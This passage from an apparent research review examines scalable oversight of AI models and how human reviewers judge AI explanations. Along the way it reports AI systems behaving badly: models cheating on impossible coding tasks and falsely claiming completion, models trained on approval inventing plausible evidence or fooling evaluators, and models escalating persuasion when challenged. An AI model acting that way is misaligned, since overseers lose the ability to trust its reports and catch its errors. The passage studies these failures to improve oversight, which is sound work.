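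The size of the verifier also mattered. The procedure became unstable and produced poor solutions when the verifier had used a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to deceive over the rounds. Verifiers between these extremes worked better, although Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that other settings would have worked at the extremes. If the result holds, a model trained to satisfy one kind of checker may not suit a much weaker or stronger one.

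### Separating the solution from the explanation

A developer might avoid the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another explain the answer. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. Training rewarded the translator for making correct answers convincing and penalized it for making wrong ones convincing.

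On 1,024 grade-school maths problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of the original procedure reached only 22.3%. They note that it gave the model no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of the apparent gain from avoiding the tax. They did not test whether people could judge the translated solutions more accurately.

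The translator gave the same final answer as the solver 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee call this faithfulness, but in a weaker sense than the one used so far, because a translator could replace a lucky guess with a tidy proof. This would be harmless if the overseer only needed to know whether the answer was right and could check the proof, but misleading if she wanted to know how the system worked, for example to predict whether it would succeed on the next problem.

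### Measuring the legibility of reasoning text

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and recent attempts to measure the legibility of this text seem to disagree. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the reasoning of five models on difficult problems the models had solved correctly. It rated legibility (whether a person could follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum score, and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%.

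In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether weaker models could use the reasoning of stronger ones. They gave small models the beginnings of 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models and recorded whether the small models could finish the problems. The main score for each of the 12 models is the small models' average accuracy over beginnings of every length, from the first 2% of the text to all of it. More accurate models tended to have less usable reasoning (correlation −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for usability, but the third most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking, ranked first.

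Two models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1, appear in both studies. Emmons and colleagues' rater gave them 99.7% and 99.2% for legibility, respectively, but R1 ranked third for usability, far above GPT-OSS-120B. The models' coverage scores agree better with the usability ranking, at 96.7% for GPT-OSS-120B and 98.1% for R1. A reader may be able to follow every sentence of an explanation that skips a step she needs.

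Roytburg and colleagues also had small models judge whether reasoning was correct. On maths problems, the small models' warnings were more reliable for models whose reasoning had scored well on usability. On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared or reversed after the researchers allowed for length, perhaps because the small models lacked the facts to check the claims. The more usable reasoning also tended to be longer, which fits the earlier finding that detail helps when it gives readers something to test.

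Among problems that all 12 models had solved, usability had almost no correlation (about −0.08) with the scores from two reward models trained on preferences. Training against such reward models would therefore do little to encourage reasoning that a weaker reader can use. Neither study tested how accurately people judged the reasoning, so how well either measure predicts an overseer's verdicts remains uncertain.

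### Interpreting feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

Developers could also leave explanations as they are and interpret the evaluator's feedback differently. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a simulated robot hand that evaluators watched on video. The hand sometimes hovered in front of a ball, and evaluators who thought it was holding the ball gave it positive feedback. Ordinary training then rewards hovering. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could instead treat their feedback as approval of grasping.

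Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as "grasps the ball", each with some worth to the evaluator. In simplified form:

true value = Σ (degree to which feature is present) × (worth of feature)

feedback = Σ (degree to which evaluator believes feature is present) × (worth of feature)

Suppose the manager gives a fix 8 points for stopping appointments from moving and 5 for preserving old bookings. She gives 13 to a fix she believes does both and 8 to one she believes only stops the movement. From those two scores, the developer can work out both values. But if she believes every fix she sees does both, the developer learns only that the two are worth 13 together, and can't tell how she would value a fix that does just one.

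Lang and Forré's main condition, completeness, rules out this ambiguity. It holds, in particular, when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across her observations that their linear combinations cover every combination of features that can occur. If stopping the movement always preserves old bookings in reality, it is enough to know what the two are worth together.

In the basic theory, the developer must also know which features the evaluator cares about, what she believes about each observation and which features the behaviour really has. The last requirement is hard to meet in oversight, because the developer could use the method to learn that the manager wants working fixes, but not whether a particular fix works. Lang and Forré relax these assumptions by allowing a broader model that can represent the evaluator's values and feedback without matching her concepts exactly, and they suggest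 building it from large AI models. They haven't tested the proposal experimentally. Explanations complicate the proposal because they change the evaluator's beliefs, so the developer would have to model what she believes after reading them.

### Errors that survive review

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at AISI, argues that training AI agents on human approval to do safety research leaves errors concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. On tasks where people's judgement is systematically flawed, their feedback removes the errors they notice and may reward the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes unlike those of people, use arguments that people can't follow and produce more work than people can review carefully. Because agents share training data and weights, several may make the same mistake, so their agreement may be weak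 evidence that a result is right.

This claim rests mostly on argument. The paper reports no experiment of its own, but it cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These rates show that models misreport their work under pressure, but they don't measure how hard the misreports are to detect, and the paper acknowledges that reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Wen and colleagues came closer to a direct test, finding that evaluators missed more errors after models were trained on human approval. But those models produced short answers and programs with known solutions, and nobody has shown that errors in agents' research escape review more often than errors in human research.

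Training on human approval can reduce an agent's total errors while making a larger share of them subtle. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, half obvious and half subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes exactly the errors they caught, the next batch of reports will contain 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. The reviewers will then catch 9 errors, down from 50, and miss 41, also down from 50. If they judge the agent by the errors they find, they will think it has become more than five times as reliable, when its errors have only halved.

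## What helps and harms evaluators in full review tasks

Many of the experiments described so far isolate one part of an evaluator's work, such as following a path through a maze. In a full review, the evaluator reads a submission, applies several criteria, decides what to look up and gives a verdict that other people may act on. Studies of full reviews usually compare people with and without AI help, or one kind of help with another. They rarely vary the complexity of an explanation, so they are better evidence on whether to offer an explanation than on how long or technical it should be.

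### Screening applications with and without narratives

MIT Solve runs yearly funding challenges for social-impact projects, and its screeners decide which applications go on to the next stage of evaluation. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report a field experiment in which 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each, on 48 real applications. The screeners made some decisions without AI help, and for others they saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject the application, either alone or with a written rationale, which the researchers call a narrative.

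*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the screeners were 72 experts affiliated with MIT Solve and 156 people from its wider community. Each worked under two of the three conditions, chosen at random, and GPT-4 generated the recommendations. Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an application than screeners without it.

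The effect of the narratives depended on the grounds for the recommendation. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, screeners followed the recommendation about equally often with and without a narrative. When the grounds were subjective criteria, which call for personal opinion, they followed it 12 percentage points more often with a narrative. Experts and non-experts responded similarly. Narratives may have mattered more for subjective criteria because screeners can check a fact in the application but can only compare an opinion with their own.

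Screeners who saw an AI recommendation were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with it than those who did not, according to the working-paper abstract reprinted in an Ethical Psychology post (2025). The effect was strongest when the AI advised rejection. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of a later version of the paper, reports agreement of roughly 75% in both AI conditions and 54% among people working alone. Those working alone never saw the recommendations they agreed with, so only the difference of about 21 points reflects the AI's influence.

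In the published accounts, narratives led to no better decisions than bare recommendations. The accounts differ on whether screeners given narratives did better than screeners working without AI. In the 2025 abstract, both AI conditions outperformed human-only screening. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a later version in which only bare recommendations improved decisions, while narratives caused screeners to reject substantially more applications that an expert panel would have advanced.

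Extra agreement without extra quality is an odd combination if the AI is usually right. Let a be the share of recommendations that are right. Then

change in correct decisions = a × (extra agreement with right advice) − (1 − a) × (extra agreement with wrong advice)

Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time. If narratives raised agreement with its advice by 10 percentage points whether the advice was right or wrong, correct decisions would rise by 7 − 3 = 4 points. For decision quality to stay the same, agreement with wrong advice would have to rise 7/3 times as much as agreement with right advice, for example by 14 points compared with 6. The lack of a measured improvement could therefore mean that narratives were especially persuasive when the AI was wrong, or that they helped a little and the experiment was too noisy to detect it. Wright's quotations from the later paper favour the first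 explanation, since the paper reports that narratives suppressed "productive overrides", where a screener rightly rejects the AI's advice.

"Wrong" here means a decision differed from the expert reviewers' verdict. Nobody knows how the rejected projects would have turned out, and experts can reasonably disagree about matters of opinion.

Mouse-tracking data showed that screeners who clicked more on the AI's advice to reject on objective grounds were more likely to override it, particularly when it came with a narrative. Lane and colleagues interpret this as a sign of scrutiny. But screeners who already doubted the advice had a reason to click on it, so their clicks may have resulted from doubt rather than caused it.

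It is uncertain how well the result applies to an agent that explains its own work. GPT-4 was assessing other people's applications, and its narratives supporting rejection had the most influence. The hospital's agent will nearly always argue for approval. The result applies more directly to an AI monitor that flags suspicious actions and explains why. It suggests that a fluent explanation from such a monitor could lead a reviewer to block sound work.

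### Following advice because it is usually good

A recommendation can strongly influence a reviewer's verdict even when the reviewer has all the material. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a large experiment on résumé screening, people without AI recommendations chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When they saw recommendations that favoured one group, their choices closely followed the bias, whichever group it favoured and however severe it was.

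Better AI can make evaluators less careful. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* summarises an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. The applicants had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew their scores, but these were not obvious from their résumés. Recruiters with higher-quality AI performed worse than those with lower-quality AI. They spent less time on each résumé and followed the recommendations more blindly, while recruiters with the weaker AI stayed alert and improved with practice. The cost-benefit account of checking would predict this result.

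Medical judgements may show a similar pattern. DHInsights (2026), a trade publication, reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin lesions from images. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation. In some situations, the explanation seemed to do more harm than good.

### Why an early success may not last

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic reported that people who could talk with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than the model alone or people without it. This seemed encouraging for scalable oversight because it suggested that people could get reliable answers from an unreliable model by questioning it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts from that study in *Confirmation Bias*.

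In 399 conversations about factual multiple-choice questions, people who answered correctly took fewer turns on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). Accuracy was highest when people had not talked to the model about the question. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, so the pattern does not prove that conversation hurt accuracy, but it also does not support the idea that cross-examination produced the gains.

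Recchia and colleagues suggest a simpler strategy: answer the question yourself if you know the answer, and otherwise accept the model's. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right on a share p, independently of what she knows. Her accuracy is then

k + (1 − k) × p

With k = 30% and p = 70%, she gets 79% right, 9 points more than the model, without detecting any errors on questions she could not answer herself. On harder questions with a better model, say k = 5% and p = 95%, she gets 95.25% right, only a quarter of a point more than the model, so an overseer who relies on this strategy contributes least on the work that most needs overseeing.

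The strategy cannot explain all of the earlier study's results. Bowman's participants also answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full, so they could not have known the answers beforehand. On those questions, conversation length was not significantly related to accuracy.

### Two experiments on helping people check a model

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on which most participants could do little better than guess. The questions came from contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. Each had two possible answers, and participants knew the model was usually but not always right.

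In the first experiment, 192 online participants answered four questions each after talking freely with a language model. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. In the second, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For every question, they estimated the probability of each answer before seeing GPT-4's answer and reasoning, after seeing them, and again after about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its claims.

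| Experiment | Help | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | Conversation | 69% |
| First | Arguments for both answers, then conversation | 73% |
| Second | Model's answer, then online research | 74% |
| Second | Model's answer and research questions, then online research | 73% |
| Both | None (the model alone) | 75% |

No group did better than someone who accepted every answer from the model. In the first experiment, people who only talked with the model did significantly worse than this baseline. The research questions in the second experiment made no significant difference to accuracy, and in the first wave of 67 participants, people who received them did slightly worse than people who didn't. Experts later reviewed the research questions for the answers that GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought that only 39% of these questions would have led a non-expert towards the right answer. Among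 those the model had marked as high priority, the figure was still only 55%.

Beating simple deference is harder than it sounds. On a question with two answers, each wrong answer that an evaluator rejects gains her one correct verdict, and each right answer that she rejects loses her one. With H and F again as the shares of wrong and right answers that she rejects, she does better than deference only if

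(1 − p) × H > p × F, or H/F > p/(1 − p)

To reject more wrong answers than right ones, an evaluator must reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones when the model is right 75% of the time, and at more than 19 times the rate when it is right 95% of the time. With a sensitivity (d') of 1, she can do this at 75% accuracy while catching up to about half of the errors. At 95%, she would have to reject so few answers that she caught fewer than 2% of the errors.

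Recchia and colleagues recommend deferring to the model as a baseline for future tests, which makes sense if the aim is to produce more correct answers than the model does. An overseer who cares much more about missed failures than false alarms could fall below that baseline and still be useful. To assess such an overseer, researchers should also report the share of errors caught and the number of false alarms.

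### Growing surer of a wrong answer

Participants had twenty minutes to research each question, far more than most reviewers get, and could use any website that didn't rely on generative AI. On average, their confidence in the model's answer continued to rise after the research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did give them some information about which answers were correct.

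Participants' accounts suggest how this happened. Many became more confident when they found nothing that contradicted the model. One found no "information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

Failing to find a contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but usually not much. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and a search turns up a contradiction for 20% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones. A search that finds no contradiction should then raise confidence in an answer from 75% to 79%. A person who updated this way would have 79% confidence in four out of five wrong answers and 0% in the fifth, so her average confidence in wrong answers would fall from 75% to 63%. Participants'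 average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, so they had probably overestimated how likely their research was to expose a mistake, or misread what they found.

The finding is based on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, in fields where participants had almost no training. A lawyer would recognise a misapplied rule of evidence much sooner than they would. But the hospital manager reviewing code is in roughly the participants' position, and might read about time zones for an hour, find no problem, and treat that as a test of the fix.

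### Supervising agents through summaries and logs

An agent's work adds the problem of finding what to check. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes oversight of agents as supervising them so that people can recognise and address their failures, and points out that a user who gives an agent a goal also leaves it to decide how to pursue the goal. A reviewer has to judge those decisions from some record of them. A full log shows everything but takes a long time to read, and a summary is quick to read but may leave out the step that went wrong:

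chance of catching a fault = chance that the record shows it × chance that the reviewer notices it there

Suppose a reviewer notices a faulty step 20% of the time in a full log of 195 steps and 60% of the time in a summary of 20 steps. If the summary includes half of all faulty steps, she catches 30% of faults with the summary, compared with 20% with the log. If the summary includes only a fifth of them, she catches 12%. A summary written by the agent may well leave out most faulty steps, because an agent is unlikely to mention a mistake it didn't detect.

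The user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* and *Looks Fine to Me* showed that reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to which display works better. Developers comparing logs and summaries would do better to plant faults or record known ones, then count how many of them reviewers find.

### Judging before seeing the AI's view

A reviewer who gives her own verdict first can't simply adopt the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos at Harvard, reports the best-known test. In the experiment, 199 participants made decisions about food with an AI's help. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. The apartment-price experiments described earlier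 also gave some support to judging first.

People dislike designs that make them think harder. Buçinca's participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, users of consumer products tend to abandon systems that demand more thought, even when the extra thought would improve their decisions. Buçinca's designs also gave the most help to participants who were already inclined to think hard, so they may be least useful to the reviewers who most need help.

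Forming a judgement before seeing the model's answer protects a reviewer only if she has some basis for that judgement. All participants in Recchia's longer experiment recorded their own view first, and they still became more confident in the model's wrong answers. A firm first answer can also lead people to ignore good advice. In the bird experiment by Casolin and colleagues, all participants answered first, and they favoured their own answers.

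With *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, reviewers complete their own assessment first. The tool then displays it beside the AI's and highlights the differences. This could direct reviewers' attention to the cases where a second look is most useful. It also doubles much of the work, and no published trial comparable to Buçinca's has tested the design.

### Evidence and detail on request

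If reviewers accept a fluent explanation instead of checking the output, a developer could show them only the evidence and let them draw their own conclusions. Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) with people who checked the factual accuracy of AI outputs. An AI assistant improved the raters' accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, its confidence and an explanation. Showing only search results and relevant evidence led them to trust it more appropriately.

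*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a related experiment with 308 participants, found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both studies used questions with factual answers that people could look up. An overseer has a harder time finding evidence that a new piece of code is safe or that a research plan is sound.

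Evidence takes longer to read than a verdict, and someone has to select it. The hospital's agent could show the manager one booking that now appears on the right day and omit three that don't. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on human approval invented more plausible evidence, so the reviewer needs excerpts she can trace to a source the agent does not control, such as the booking records.

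Giving detail on request addresses a different failure, the overload that led people to miss the apartment with three bathrooms. The reviewer sees a short account and opens the rest when she wants it. Buçinca's experiment included a version in which people had to ask for the AI's suggestion, but that version tested whether asking for advice makes people think more, not whether hiding details helps them find errors. Its use for long explanations remains a proposal. Detail on request adds little reading time, but a reviewer who doesn't suspect a problem won't open the section that would have revealed it.

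### Neutral wording and stated uncertainty

Another model could rewrite every explanation in the same plain style before the reviewer sees it, so that an assertive tone or jargon doesn't sway the reviewer. This is also only a proposal, and the closest evidence comes from experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, in which rewording an explanation changed how much people trusted the answer.

Whether neutral wording helps depends on what the original wording conveyed. If an agent sounds equally confident about its right and wrong fixes, removing the confidence doesn't make it harder for the manager to tell them apart. If it sounds confident mainly when it is right, as in the earlier example where tone alone gave her a d' of 1.41, neutral wording reduces her d' to 0. A rewriter could also drop an important hedge or hide a contradiction, removing one of the few signs that make people doubt a wrong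 answer. A developer would therefore need to check that the rewritten explanation makes the same claims, and to replace informative tone with a better signal of whether the fix is right.

Stated uncertainty is the natural replacement. The experiments on hedging suggest that it can improve decisions but may put people off the system, and that it fails when the model is confidently wrong. Bridgers and colleagues also found that a combination of features that included displayed confidence led to over-reliance.

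They had more success when they used the AI's confidence to decide whether to count its verdict or the human's, which was more accurate than relying on either alone. Suppose an AI checker correctly judges 95% of the 70 fixes on which it is confident and 60% of the other 30, while the manager correctly judges 75% of the fixes in each group. If she handles only the 30 uncertain ones, together they reach 66.5 + 22.5 = 89 correct verdicts, compared with 84.5 for the AI alone and 75 for the manager alone.

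MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes its use of a tool of this kind, which estimated each application's chance of advancing and sorted applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". Staff decided the last group. In the invented example, 3.5 of the 11 remaining errors are confident mistakes, from fixes that no person sees. If these include the dangerous ones, the gain in average accuracy is misleading. Reviewers would also have to check a random sample of the confident cases.

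### Arguments on both sides

Arguments for both answers give reviewers objections they would have to think of themselves if an explanation argued for only one. In Recchia's first experiment, these two-sided arguments brought accuracy to 73%, no longer significantly below the model's 75%. According to the extended version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), they improved accuracy in the cases where the model was wrong, which an overseer cares about most. However, they brought no overall advantage, and the study had few questions per person. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the clearest advantage of two-sided explanations was that they did not make people more willing to accept answers.

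The reviewer has about twice as much to read. The method also fails if the model can argue equally well for a falsehood, because she then has two persuasive texts that cancel each other out. The method may also create doubt about answers that were never in question.

In debate, two copies of a model argue against each other in front of a judge. Recchia and colleagues note that judges do better with debate than with a single adviser when the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. A real model is usually right, so following it is a much better strategy than it was in those tests. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges in which debate or a similar method had beaten a capable model that argued for the answer it thought correct.

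Okoone reports that Lane and colleagues also propose giving screeners reasons both for and against each application. They haven't tested this. In their setting, it might counter the tendency to reject, because screeners would see a narrative in favour of the project as well as one against it.

### Questions put to the model

The best evidence so far gives only weak support for letting reviewers question a model about its explanations. Questions can clarify an explanation, expose a contradiction or lead to a claim the reviewer can test, and they take only the time of the conversation. But in Recchia's first experiment, people who could question the model freely did worse than they would have by accepting all its answers, and in Bowman's data, longer conversations were associated with lower accuracy.

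The model's replies are further explanations and can be just as persuasive. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes a study of management consultants who used a language model to recommend business decisions. When they tried to validate its output, the model responded with appeals to logic, trust and emotion, and with large amounts of unrequested data and analysis. Hila Lifshitz of the University of Warwick told MIT Sloan that systems like GPT-4 use more persuasion when challenged. Newer models may behave differently, but any model trained on human approval has some incentive to win over a doubtful reviewer.

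The kind of question the manager asks probably matters. Asking "Are you sure this is the cause?" will get her another argument for the fix, while asking which booking would still be wrong if the diagnosis were mistaken may get her something she can look up in the hospital's own records. None of the experiments described here compared the two kinds of question.

MIT Sloan also describes a proposal to leave the questioning to "judge agents", language models that criticise another model's output and raise counterarguments alongside the people reviewing it. A judge agent could review far more output than a person can. But if it was trained on much the same data as the model it criticises, it may miss the same errors, and the manager would then have a second fluent argument that the fix was sound.
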